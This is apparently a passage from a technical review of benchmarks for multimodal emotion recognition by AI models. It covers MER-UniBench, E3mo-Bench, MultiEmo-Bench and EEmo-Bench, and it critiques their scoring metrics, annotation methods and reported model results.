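The first was described by Lian, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MER 2023*. It had 411 clean clips and 412 with background noise or blurred pictures. The score combines the F1 for emotion categories with the error in rating valence:

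combined = F1 − 0.25 × mean squared error of valence

The organisers' baseline system scored 0.56 on the clean clips and 0.41 on the noisy ones. The winning team's score fell only from 0.70 to 0.68. Another team placed fifth on the clean track with 0.68 but scored 0.37 on the noisy one. Rankings on clean clips poorly predict how well a system handles noise, though a team may have put less work into one of the tracks.

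For the next year's challenge, Lian, Wen and colleagues (*MER 2024*, 2024) split 2,339 newly labelled clips into equal halves and damaged one half. They mixed in other people's speech at 5 to 10 decibels below the speaker (about a third to a tenth of the speaker's power). They avoided music and everyday noises because thunder or a pleasant breeze might change a clip's emotion. To blur the picture, they shrank it by a factor of 1, 2 or 4 and enlarged it again.

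The table gives the weighted F1 of simple classifiers that each used a single signal. The names in the table refer to the programs that extracted the features.

| Features | Signal | Clean half | Noisy half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large | Voice | 69.2 | 53.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0-base | Voice | 68.1 | 53.9 |
| emotion2vec | Voice | 59.0 | 45.7 |
| CLIP-large | Picture | 63.3 | 60.0 |
| VideoMAE-base | Picture | 47.4 | 48.5 |

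Background speech lowered the voice classifiers' scores by 13 to 16 points, while blur lowered the picture classifiers' scores little or not at all. Voice went from being the better signal on clean clips to the worse one on noisy clips. This doesn't show that faces withstand damage better than voices in general, because about a third of the random draws used a blur factor of 1, which leaves the picture unchanged. The clean and noisy halves also contain different clips. If the organisers split them at random, chance differences of a few points are possible, which may be why VideoMAE-base did slightly better on the noisy half.

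*Emotion-LLaMA* (2024) reports that a system built on its model won the noisy track by about 1.5 points, or some 17 clips. The teams knew the two types of noise in advance, and the organisers encouraged them to add noise to their training clips, so their scores show how well a system can prepare for known damage. The rules of Lin and colleagues are meant to test how a system copes with damage that its developers did not expect. None of the four tracks in *MER 2026* (2026) concerns noise.

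### The same dialogues with one signal at a time

In *AV-EMO-Reasoning*, Zhou, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave three models the same turns of dialogue with sound and picture, with sound only, and with picture only. The sound-only version repeats the first frame of the video for the whole clip, and the picture-only version replaces the speech with noise. The models choose among neutral, happy, angry and sad.

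Some of the dialogues are synthetic, with text from GPT-4, a generated voice and an animated face. The others are recordings of real people talking face to face. The table shows the results for the recordings.

| Model | Both signals | Sound only | Picture only | Macro F1, both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 72% | 58% | 77% | 0.29 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 76% | 72% | 76% | 0.36 |
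| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 77% | 55% | 79% | 0.36 |

Every model did at least as well from the picture alone as from both signals. The turns are the same, so a difference in difficulty can't explain this. The result is weak evidence that the models read emotion mainly from the face, because replacing the speech with noise may have made them choose the most common label more often. One label, probably "neutral", must be far more common than the rest, since an accuracy of 77% could not go with a macro F1 of 0.36 if the labels were balanced. A program that was right 77% of the time by always giving that label would have a macro F1 of 0.22, and the models are not far above that.

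A fourth condition supports this reading. Zhou and colleagues combined the sound of one clip with the picture from another in which the same speaker expressed the opposite emotion. On the real recordings, the models' answers matched the voice in 64% to 76% of these cases and the face in 2% to 11%. Models that could score 77% from the face alone would be unlikely to follow it so rarely when it disagreed with the voice.

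The sound-only condition doesn't fully exclude the face either, because the frozen first frame may show an expression. The accuracies on real recordings are all whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 turns and a margin of error of 8 to 10 points. Zhou and colleagues report macro F1 only for the condition with both signals. Macro F1 for the other two would show whether the models recognised emotions from the picture or guessed "neutral" when they had no sound.

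## MER-UniBench: scoring emotions named in the model's own words

In one Chinese television clip, a woman says in a low voice, looking down, that the relationships on her floor of the building are getting complicated and that she had better speak less in future. Annotators who had six emotions to choose from labelled the clip "surprise", while a freer annotation lists pressure, unease and surprise. In another clip, a woman jokes that even illiterate people can enjoy films, and the label "happy" covers humour, mockery and irony. Most of these have no equivalent in a list of six or seven emotions, and a majority vote keeps only one label.

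Without a list of labels to choose from, a model may answer "anxious" or "uneasy" when the reference label is "worried". Both are good answers, but a program that compares spellings marks them wrong. Open-vocabulary scoring therefore needs a rule for deciding which words count as the same.

### Scoring a set of words

Both clips come from the dataset that Lian, Sun and colleagues (2024) built in *OV-MER* to test open-vocabulary recognition. It started with 332 clips and 236 different emotion words, and most clips have two to four labels. GPT-4V described three frames of each clip, and SALMONN described the sound. Annotators corrected these descriptions in two rounds, and GPT-3.5 merged them with the subtitles and extracted the emotion words. The English and Chinese versions gave somewhat different words, so the team combined the two lists and checked the result by hand.

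A model's reply goes through similar steps:

1. A language model extracts the emotion words from the reply.
2. A program reduces each word to a base form, so "happiness" becomes "happy".
3. It merges synonyms, so "joyful" also becomes "happy".
4. It replaces each word with the name of a broader group.
5. It compares the set of groups in the reply with the set in the reference.

The groups can come from a language model that sorts the words by meaning, or from an emotion wheel, a diagram with broad emotions at the centre and finer ones towards the rim. Psychologists don't agree on one wheel, so the researchers used five. The comparison then uses precision and recall for sets:

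precision = groups in both sets / groups in the reply

recall = groups in both sets / groups in the reference

F is their harmonic mean, as in the ordinary F1. In an invented example, the reference for a clip is "worried, disappointed" and the model's reply yields "anxious, uneasy, angry". The table shows that reply's scores under four invented groupings.

| Grouping | Reference set | Reply set | Precision | Recall | F |
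|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact words | worried, disappointed | anxious, uneasy, angry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synonyms, with "uneasy" kept separate | worried, disappointed | worried, uneasy, angry | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| Wheel of basic emotions | fear, sadness | fear, anger | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Pleasantness and arousal | unpleasant and agitated, unpleasant and calm | unpleasant and agitated | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |

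In the third row, "anxious" and "uneasy" both become "fear", so the model no longer loses precision for using two words for one feeling. In the last row, anger and worry fall into the same group, so the model's one real mistake no longer counts against it. Averaging the scores from the two wheels gives 0.58.

### How far the score depends on the grouping

Real scores change by similar amounts when the grouping changes. In the OV-MER tests, Lian and colleagues scored the same replies under several groupings. The table gives F out of 100 for five of the twelve models. "Middle ring" is a finer grouping and "inner ring" a coarser one, both from the same wheel.

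| Model | Word forms only | Synonyms | Groups by GPT-3.5 | Middle ring | Inner ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 28.9 | 33.2 | 53.1 | 42.3 | 57.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 27.5 | 32.5 | 52.7 | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Video-ChatGPT | 29.0 | 34.1 | 50.5 | 41.5 | 57.7 |
| SECap | 26.5 | 32.9 | 45.7 | 37.6 | 52.3 |
| Qwen-Audio | 20.5 | 23.4 | 38.1 | 26.6 | 43.9 |

Every model's score roughly doubles from the strictest grouping to the loosest, so an F of 50 can't be interpreted without knowing the grouping. The order of the models is more stable, and across the twelve models, scores from the other groupings correlate with the GPT-3.5 scores at about 0.86 to 0.94. The changes in rank still matter near the top. Chat-UniVi leads in two of the five columns and Video-ChatGPT in the other three, and SECap moves from eighth with the GPT-3.5 groups to third with synonyms.

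*MER 2025* (2025) scored twelve baselines for that year's MER challenge at a coarse and a fine level. The best, AffectGPT, got 57.4 at the coarse level and 36.4 at the fine one, but the baselines ranked in the same order at both. The choice of level therefore affects comparisons between papers much more than comparisons within one table.

Emotion wheels stay the same even if OpenAI withdraws GPT-3.5. But they group words without regard to context, so "surprised" has the same place on a wheel whether the surprise is pleasant or not.

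The word-extraction step also limits the score. When GPT-3.5 extracted labels from the human-checked English descriptions, which were also the source of the reference labels, its labels scored only 80.1 against the reference. The best model, GPT-4V, scored 55.5, about 25 points below this practical ceiling. GPT-4V also wrote the first drafts of the visual descriptions, so the reference may favour details that GPT-4V tends to describe.

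GPT-3.5 scored 46.0 from the subtitles alone, higher than seven of the sixteen model setups that also used the sound or the pictures. In those seven cases, the extra description of the clip apparently lowered the score.

### Nine datasets and three metrics

*AffectGPT* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined an enlarged version of this dataset with eight older ones to make MER-UniBench. Its 12,799 test clips each focus on one person. The researchers wanted one benchmark on which a model could always answer in free text, even when the reference is a single label from a short list.

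| Task | Datasets | Clips | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained emotion | OV-MERD+ | 532 | F over sets of labels |
| Basic emotion | MER2023, MER2024, IEMOCAP, MELD | 5,431 | Hit rate |
| Sentiment | MOSI, MOSEI, CH-SIMS, CH-SIMS v2 | 6,836 | Weighted F1, positive or negative |

The model describes the person's emotional state, and Qwen2.5 extracts the emotion words. For sentiment, Qwen2.5 then converts those words into positive, negative or neutral. For basic emotions, the program checks whether the reference label's group appears anywhere among the groups in the reply:

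hit = 1 if group(reference) is in groups(reply), otherwise 0

The hit rate is the average over all clips and all five wheels. Like the multi-label score in MME-Emotion, it does not penalize wrong labels. Lian and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that extra words may be correct, since somebody labelled "angry" may also be hurt, and the old datasets have no labels to check this. They leave a penalty for wrong words to future work.

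Neutral clips probably cause the opposite problem, because the extraction prompt instructs Qwen2.5 to return an empty list if it finds no clear emotion. A model that accurately describes a calm speaker may therefore get no credit. This would help explain why, despite the generous metric, only AffectGPT, mPLUG-Owl and Qwen-Audio beat the 48% that always answering "neutral" would score on MELD.

The overall score is the plain average over the nine datasets. Open-vocabulary scoring that penalizes wrong words therefore makes up one ninth of it, and sentiment, where the correct answer is always one of two, makes up four ninths.

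### Why AffectGPT leads

The team that built the benchmark also built AffectGPT, a model that combines audio and facial input in a separate step before the language model receives them. Each score in the basic-emotion and sentiment columns below is an average over four datasets.

| Model | Fine-grained | Basic emotion | Sentiment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectGPT | 62.5 | 68.4 | 84.2 | 74.8 |
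| Emotion-LLaMA | 53.0 | 58.8 | 72.3 | 64.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 48.2 | 55.4 | 73.1 | 62.5 |
| Chat-UniVi | 48.0 | 55.3 | 63.1 | 57.9 |
| SALMONN | 45.0 | 48.3 | 70.7 | 57.9 |
| Otter | 16.6 | 20.7 | 53.5 | 34.8 |

AffectGPT's lead doesn't seem to come from listing many emotions. On the fine-grained task, which does penalise wrong words, its precision (62.2) is close to its recall (63.0).

Most of the model's lead comes from its training data. Lian and colleagues had other models describe 115,595 clips, then discarded descriptions whose emotion disagreed with a vote among classifiers trained on human labels. Trained on the remaining 31,327 clips, the model scored 74.8 overall, compared with 68.9 when trained on the unfiltered set and 58.2 when trained on the human-written descriptions in MAFW. Removing the step that combines sound and face lowered the score by only 1.8 points.

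The training clips come from the unlabelled part of MER2024, which consists of Chinese films and television, and the benchmark is weighted toward such material. AffectGPT beat the best rival by an average of 10.6 points on the five Chinese datasets and 4.6 points on the four English ones. On MOSI it led SALMONN by only 0.3 points.

The words of the dialogue also matter more than the headline result suggests. AffectGPT scored 67.4 from the transcript alone, higher than any rival scored with all its inputs. It scored 60.1 from sound alone and 60.5 from the face alone.

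### High on one benchmark and low on another

AffectGPT scored only 11.9% for recognition on MME-Emotion, partly because models had to choose from a list of emotions. Its training rewarded descriptions and gave it little practice at choosing a label. Suppose the reference for a clip is "surprise" and AffectGPT writes that a man is nervous, dissatisfied and surprised. MER-UniBench would count this as correct. With a closed list, the model has to choose one label, and it loses the point if it chooses "angry" or writes a paragraph without a listed word.

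*E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the form of the answer doesn't fully explain AffectGPT's low scores. On yes/no and multiple-choice questions about the emotions that people in the clips express, AffectGPT scored 40.0%, about the same as guessing. On open-vocabulary questions about the same clips, it got an F of 36.9 with a wheel-based metric, well below most general models, even though it specialises in free description.

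Gao and colleagues list AffectGPT among the video-only models, so it apparently ran without the audio it was designed to use. The clips also came from other collections. Either difference could explain the drop, as could a tendency to name emotions the way its training data does.

R1-Omni, trained with rewards for giving the correct label, had the reverse pattern. It got 55.3% on the expressed-emotion questions with fixed answers, well above chance, but an F of only 32.5 on the open ones. It may name a single emotion where the reference has several.

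### Which description people prefer

Reducing a description to a few words discards most of it, including the cues, the strength of the feeling and how it changes. Comparing whole descriptions with a reference text keeps these, but the reference may be incomplete. In *EmoPrefer*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoid using a reference by asking which of two descriptions better fits the person in the clip.

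The researchers took 1,368 clips that appear in two datasets of emotion descriptions, so each clip had two texts. Three master's students from their laboratory watched each clip and chose one of the texts or a tie. The researchers kept a clip only if all three students agreed. The published percentages are consistent with 574 remaining clips, 562 of them with a clear preference, so this rule removed more than half of the clips.

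The researchers then tested whether an MLLM could replace the students. The best judge, Qwen2.5-Omni, reached a weighted F1 of 67.2 on the clear preferences, compared with about 50 for guessing. When the researchers swapped the order of the two texts, its answer stayed the same on 79% of clips.

Lian and colleagues compare the 67.2 with the average agreement between pairs of students, 69.3% without ties, which they treat as an upper bound. But the 69.3% must include clips on which the students disagreed, since agreement on unanimous clips is 100% by definition. The models were tested only on the unanimous clips, so comparing the two numbers understates how far the models are from human judgement.

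A judge might also do well by recognising the style of one dataset. In a small comparison of the same two datasets in the AffectGPT paper, annotators preferred the team's descriptions in 59% of judgements and the other dataset's in 27%. If that ratio holds here, a program that always picked the team's descriptions would be right on about 69% of the pairs where annotators had a clear preference, though its weighted F1 would be only about 56.

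Preference judgements between two descriptions don't require a list of emotion labels, an emotion wheel or a perfect reference description, but they only rank the descriptions, and the better one may still be wrong. They also require comparing every pair of models on every clip, which comes to 190,000 judgements for 20 models and 1,000 clips. A reliable automatic judge would therefore be valuable, but one whose verdict changes on a fifth of clips is not yet good enough.

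### Open labels with ratings

E3mo-Bench keeps open labels but adds ratings of valence, arousal and dominance, which don't require grouping synonyms. It has 12,314 questions about 2,524 videos from eight collections. Of the questions, 9,790 have fixed answers, roughly half about one video and half about a pair, and 2,524 ask the model to name emotions in its own words. The question count excludes the rating task.

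Each video tests either expressed or evoked emotion. Gao and colleagues sorted the videos with a face detector, putting clips with clear faces in the expressed set and those without in the evoked set. This makes clear which emotion the question is about, but it excludes cases in which a visible person feels one thing and the viewer another.

To score open labels, the researchers report the wheel-based F and a second measure that uses distance. A lexicon gives each emotion word a position on the three scales, and the program merges near-duplicates. It then matches each word in the reference to the closest word in the reply, and the reverse, with

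similarity = exp(−d² / s²)

where d is the distance between the two words and s is set so that a quarter of all word pairs are closer than s. A pair exactly that far apart gets 0.37. The score combines the two directions like an F1 and includes a mild penalty if one set is larger.

The distance measure penalizes confusing surprise with joy less than confusing anger with joy, while both count as complete misses with a wheel. But a word also gets partial credit for sharing a mood with the correct one even if it means something else, and the score depends on the lexicon and on s instead of on a wheel. The two measures rank the models similarly. On evoked emotion, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni both score 60.5 with the wheel and differ by 0.7 points with the distance measure. Gao and colleagues read this as proof of deeper reasoning in Qwen2.5-Omni, but the gap is far too small to support that conclusion.

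### Recovering ratings from comparisons

People find it hard to place a clip at 6 rather than 7 for dominance, and easier to say which of two clips shows more of it. Gao and colleagues first had 15 volunteers rate 400 clips from 1 to 9 and kept 383 as fixed anchors. They rated the other 2,141 by a procedure called Bayesian Pairwise Alignment, which runs separately for each scale:

1. **Start with a guess.** Models label the clip, and the lexicon turns the labels into a rough score between 2 and 8 with a large uncertainty.
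2. **Choose a pair.** Half of the pairs match uncertain clips with similar scores, 30% match a clip with a nearby anchor, and 20% link clips far apart on the scale.
3. **Ask a person.** The annotator watches both clips and answers that A is higher, B is higher or they are similar. A quick update adjusts both scores, only to help choose the next pairs.
4. **Refit everything.** At intervals, the program finds the set of scores that best explains all the answers so far, while holding the anchors fixed and pulling each clip towards its starting guess.
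5. **Stop.** The process ends when the average uncertainty falls below 0.4.

The refit uses a probability for each answer. If clips A and B have scores a and b,

P(A higher) = Λ(a − b − δ)

P(B higher) = Λ(b − a − δ)

where Λ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), δ sets how close two clips must be to seem similar, and "similar" takes the remaining probability. With scores of 6 and 5 and δ = 0.5, A wins with probability 0.62, B with 0.18, and the answer is "similar" with 0.20. The model also allows for careless annotators. If a person answers properly 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, the first figure becomes 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 / 3 = 0.56. Answers from people who often contradict the overall pattern therefore count for less.

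The team collected 35,639 judgements at an estimated 64% of the cost of ordinary ratings. As a check, they hid most of the anchors' scores for expressed valence and recovered them from comparisons, with a rank correlation of 0.91. They didn't run this check on arousal or dominance, which are harder to rate. The reliability of the volunteers' average ratings was 0.89 for valence, 0.73 for arousal and 0.56 for dominance.

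The starting guess also strongly influences the final ratings. With the published settings, it counts about as much as six comparisons between closely matched clips, and each clip was in roughly nine comparisons per scale. These ratings are therefore partly the models' own estimates.

### Results on E3mo-Bench

The table shows the accuracy on questions with fixed answers and the wheel-based F on open labels.

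| Model | Fixed answers, evoked | Fixed answers, expressed | Open labels, evoked | Open labels, expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 40.1% | 40.1% | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 61.7% | 67.7 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 60.1% | 61.4% | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | 58.1% | 62.4% | 62.9 | 55.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 58.0% | 61.2% | 64.0 | 55.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.7% | 57.8% | 60.2 | 52.0 |
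| AffectGPT | 37.6% | 40.0% | 36.2 | 36.9 |

The best models beat guessing by about 20 points overall but by only about 15 on pairs of videos. GPT-5.4 leads on open labels in both sets, but it also drafted the emotion lists that annotators then checked, so the scoring may favor its wording. InternVL3, which was not used to draft the lists, is only two to four points behind, which suggests that any advantage is small.

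Qwen3-Omni was the best single model on the ratings, with rank correlations on expressed emotion of 0.81 for valence, 0.71 for arousal and 0.61 for dominance. Gao and colleagues also ran the pairwise procedure with five models as annotators. On the anchors, this committee reached a correlation of 0.62 for evoked dominance, compared with 0.43 for Qwen3-Omni, but did slightly worse on expressed valence. Dominance was still the committee's weakest scale, though the human ratings also limited how high its correlation could go. Their reliability for dominance was 0.56, so even a model that predicted the true dominance of every clip would correlate with the volunteers' average at only about 0.75.

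## MultiEmo-Bench: pictures that make people feel different things

*MultiEmo-Bench* (Chen, Furusawa and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models predict the emotions that pictures evoke. For each of its 10,344 pictures, people selected every emotion it made them feel. When 20 people viewed a photograph of a cemetery, eleven chose contentment, five awe and five sadness. An older dataset labels the same picture only "sadness". Unlike E3mo-Bench, which also covers evoked emotion, *MultiEmo-Bench* uses still images and records how many people felt each emotion.

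### One candidate emotion at a time

The older labels come from a procedure that asked annotators about a single emotion per picture, not which emotion they felt most. For *Building a Large Scale Dataset for Image Emotion Recognition* (2016), You, Luo and colleagues searched Flickr and Instagram for eight emotion words and used the search word as each picture's provisional label. Five online workers then answered one question about each picture, such as "Do you feel anger seeing this image?", and the team kept the picture if at least three said yes. Members of the research group had first tried choosing among all eight emotions and found it too hard. The resulting dataset, FI, has 23,308 of the 90,000 pictures that the team submitted. About half of the contentment pictures passed, but only 12% of the anger pictures did.

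*EmoSet* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used the same method on a larger scale. Ten annotators checked each picture, and the dataset kept the 118,102 that got more than seven yes votes. Yang and colleagues argue that people answer more accurately when they have fewer choices.

A yes/no question is easier to answer, but it doesn't show which emotion is strongest. Somebody who feels mostly fear and a little anger can truthfully say yes to anger, and the dataset records only anger. A model that answers "fear" is then marked wrong. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition* (Bhattacharyya and Wang, 2025) includes a human study of why models made errors on such labels. According to Chen and colleagues, the participants often preferred GPT-4o's "wrong" answers to the labels. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result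 for text, where 53 of 59 evaluators preferred GPT-4's labels to the human ones on most samples. The old labels are still in use in AICA-Bench, which She and colleagues published in April 2026 and which draws on both FI and EmoSet.

### Twenty people, any number of emotions

Chen and colleagues collected new labels for pictures from the test sets of FI and EmoSet. Twenty online annotators saw each picture without its old label and could select one or more of eight emotions (amusement, awe, contentment, excitement, anger, disgust, fear and sadness) or "none of the above". They had to report what they felt, not what a person in the picture felt. They cast 236,998 votes, or about 1.15 per person for each picture. Most people therefore probably chose a single emotion, and the spread in the votes probably comes mainly from differences between people rather than mixed feelings within one person.

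A picture's dominant emotion is the one with the most votes. It matches the old label on only 48.5% of the pictures, but this figure exaggerates the faults of the old datasets because the benchmark over-represents pictures with doubtful labels. To find these, the team asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 whether each picture could evoke its labelled emotion. At least one model answered no for 5,279 pictures. These make up 51% of the benchmark but only about a quarter of the two test sets.

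The old labels also seem incomplete more often than wrong. In a follow-up test, Chen and colleagues chose 120 pictures on which the new dominant emotion led the old label by at least seven votes, and asked 50 people per picture which of the two they felt more. The new emotion received 57% of the answers and the old one 30%, while 8% said both and 6% neither. Even in these clear cases, more than a third of the answers included the old label.

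Pictures previously labeled "anger" now average 7.2 votes for fear and 4.8 for anger, probably because a search for "anger" finds angry faces, which frighten the viewer.

### Comparing two sets of answers

For each picture, a model answers eight separate questions of the form "Do you think this image will make people feel awe?", each with a score from 0 to 100. In the first task, the emotion it scores highest must match the dominant one. If several emotions tie for its top score, it gets partial credit.

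The second task compares all eight scores with all the votes. Chen and colleagues say that they divide votes by 20 and scores by 100, so if 12 people choose awe and 8 choose fear, the votes become 0.6 and 0.4. With v for the rescaled votes and s for the rescaled scores, they use eight measures:

- **Chebyshev distance** is the largest gap on any one emotion, max |v − s|.
- **Canberra distance** is the sum of |v − s| / (v + s), which makes errors on rarely chosen emotions count heavily.
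- **Wasserstein distance** is the least movement of votes that would turn one distribution into the other, so it depends on which emotions count as neighbours.
- **Kullback–Leibler divergence** is the sum of v × log(v / s), which is infinite if the model gives zero to an emotion that somebody felt.
- **Jensen–Shannon divergence** avoids that problem by comparing both distributions with their average, m.
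- **Cosine similarity** compares the proportions between emotions and ignores the overall size of the scores.
- **Pearson's and Spearman's correlations** measure how well the scores follow the votes and their ranking.

The formula for Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS = ½ × sum of v log₂(v / m) + ½ × sum of s log₂(s / m)

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no emotion in common. Suppose a model scores awe 80, fear 20 and everything else 0. The averages are then 0.7 for awe and 0.3 for fear, and

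JS = ½ × [0.6 log₂(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.3)] + ½ × [0.8 log₂(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.3)] = 0.035

The table compares this model with three others on the same picture. The divergence requires scores that sum to 1, so the first model's scores are rescaled for that column.

| Score for awe, fear | Dominant emotion right | Chebyshev (lower is better) | Cosine (higher is better) | Jensen–Shannon (lower is better) |
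|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 60 | Yes | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 80, 20 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.035 |
| 100, 0 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.236 |
| 40, 60 | No | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.029 |

The last model picks the wrong dominant emotion but has a lower divergence than the model with 80 and 20. The first model gets the proportions exactly right but has a worse Chebyshev distance than two of the others.

### How the models scored

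The table gives accuracy on the dominant emotion and the correlations with the votes. About 9% of the pictures have two or more emotions tied for the most votes. For these pictures, the second column accepts only one of the tied emotions, chosen at random, as correct, while the third accepts any of them.

| Model | Old label | New, one winner | New, ties accepted | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
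| GPT-5 | 44.5% | 47.9% | 51.1% | 0.631 | 0.588 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 45.2% | 48.1% | 0.629 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 43.0% | 45.9% | 0.634 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 43.1% | 42.0% | 44.9% | 0.593 | 0.604 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.7% | 41.5% | 44.4% | 0.592 | 0.586 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.8% | 41.1% | 44.1% | 0.579 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5% | 40.8% | 43.6% | 0.541 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% | 40.4% | 43.2% | 0.559 | 0.568 |
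| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.4% | 32.4% | 35.1% | 0.519 | 0.556 |
| GPT-5 nano | 28.3% | 29.2% | 31.6% | 0.423 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 25.8% | 24.4% | 26.5% | 0.345 | 0.318 |
| Half the panel against the other half | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0.700 | 0.656 |

Always answering "awe", the most common dominant emotion, would score about 20%. GPT-5's 51% is better than it looks, because on more than half of the pictures no emotion got more than ten votes. A person guessing the dominant emotion would often be wrong too, though Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

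The new labels change the middle of the ranking. With ties accepted, GPT-4o rises from sixth on the old labels to third, and Qwen3-VL-4B falls from second to fourth. GPT-5 leads either way, and the bottom three stay the same.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the old labels underestimate the models. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the new labels raise every model's score only when ties count. With one winning emotion per picture, the changes range from +4.1 points for GPT-5.1 to −1.4 for Qwen3-VL-2B, and the three smallest Qwen models score lower. The choice of pictures also lowers the scores on the old labels. Half of the pictures were chosen because GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4 had rejected the old label, and all three are among the models tested.

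GPT-4o has the best correlations but ranks third at predicting the dominant emotion. GPT-5.1 tends to give an emotion a low score when it scores another higher. For example, a picture of a face with a distorted pattern made nine annotators feel disgust and four feel fear. Both models scored fear highest, but GPT-4o gave disgust 70 and GPT-5.1 gave it 20.

The human baseline of 0.70 is the correlation between two random halves of the panel, with ten people in each. Models are compared with all 20 people, whose combined answer is steadier, so most models look closer to human agreement than they are. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction for panel size, puts the correlation between two full panels at about 2 × 0.70 / (1 + 0.70), or 0.82, well above GPT-4o's 0.634.

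The distance measures are less reliable than the correlations. GPT-5's Chebyshev distance is 0.578 in one comparison and 0.646 in another, although its correlations are identical in both. The team apparently rescaled the scores differently for each comparison, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 swap places in the ranking from one to the other.

Pooling the models' opinions didn't help much. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each read all three models' reasons and answered again, GPT-5 fell from 51.1% to 47.0% and Claude rose from 35.1% to 38.3%. One photograph of an overflowing heap of drink cans disgusted 15 of the 20 annotators, but GPT-5 lowered its disgust score from 70 to 35 after reading the other models' reasons.

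### Why people disagree

Researchers who don't want to assume that differences between annotators are mistakes call them human label variation. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) looked for its sources in three text collections: sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, short English texts that people had rated for six emotions, and Reddit comments.

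One source of disagreement is overlap between categories. When one reader of Hemingway chose anger, another chose disgust 2.4 times as often as she usually did. By contrast, one reader often chose anticipation where the other chose fear, but neither tended to assign both to the same sentence, so these two emotions were alternative interpretations rather than a blend.

Annotators also differ in how many labels they choose. Among 76 people who rated Reddit comments, individuals ranged from choosing 0.24 fewer labels per comment than others who rated the same comments to choosing 1.94 more. Most were close to the average. Some raters merged particular pairs, such as joy and excitement, more often than their general habits would predict.

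Carelessness or low effort can also look like disagreement. One reader of Hemingway labelled only 184 of the 1,677 sentences. Her macro F1 agreement with another reader was 0.08 over the whole book and 0.39 over the sentences she had labelled. Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, attribute the low agreement to limited engagement with the task. The higher figure doesn't fully correct for this, because the other two readers also agreed with each other more on those 184 sentences.

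Vote counts don't show whether different people felt different emotions or the same people felt several. In MultiEmo-Bench, 12 votes for awe and 8 for fear could come from 20 people who each chose one emotion. They could also come from 12 people who felt awe, 8 of whom also felt fear, while the remaining 8 of the 20 felt nothing. A model that predicts 60% awe and 40% fear gets the same score in both cases. Öhman and colleagues therefore recommend keeping each annotator's answers and recording blanks separately from "no emotion".

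Screening out careless annotators can also remove real differences in how people feel. Chen and colleagues rejected candidates who chose "none of the above" for at least half of the pictures in a trial. That rule excludes people who click through without looking, but also people who rarely feel moved by photographs.

### The spread of answers or only the most common one

On pictures, models reproduce part of the spread, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.63 for most of them. The most detailed study of the question so far uses text. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 2,000 Reddit comments with 28 possible labels and asked four models about each comment 40 times. They calculated each model's distribution from the share of its replies that named each emotion.

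Their mean Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human answers was between 0.45 and 0.59. A much smaller classifier trained on the same collection got 0.30. Inoshita and colleagues also measured uncertainty with entropy:

H = −(sum of p log₂ p)

Here p is the share of answers that name an emotion. Entropy is 0 when everybody agrees and 0.97 for a split of 12 to 8. Across the comments, the models' entropy correlated with the human entropy at only 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for the trained classifier, so the models predicted poorly which comments people would disagree about.

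Asking one model 40 times is not the same as asking 40 people, and the human distributions are noisy because each comment had only three to five annotators. If opinion is truly split 60 to 40 and all three annotators happen to choose the first emotion, a model that correctly reports the split gets a divergence of 0.24. But noise can't explain the whole gap, because the four models still had divergences of 0.31 to 0.56 on comments where every annotator agreed, compared with 0.10 for the classifier. The models often missed the most common label as well as the spread, so the paper's title slightly understates their errors.

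### Ranking emotions in EEmo-Bench

*EEmo-Bench* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) records evoked emotion as a ranking instead of as shares of votes. Fifteen people looked at each of 1,960 Flickr pictures, ranked up to three of seven emotions by strength, and rated valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 9. A formula combined their rankings into one reference list. Unlike a single label, a ranking can include a second and third emotion, but votes split 12 to 8 and 19 to 1 give the same order. The team averaged only the middle nine of the fifteen ratings on each scale, which leaves out the most unusual reactions.

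The benchmark has 6,773 question-answer pairs and four tasks. Nineteen models took part, but only eight of the smaller open models did the rating task. On questions about single pictures and pairs of pictures, GPT-4o scored highest with 65.3%, compared with 41.8% for guessing. On the ranking task, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored highest with 67.8 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 65.7, compared with 25.5 for guessing.

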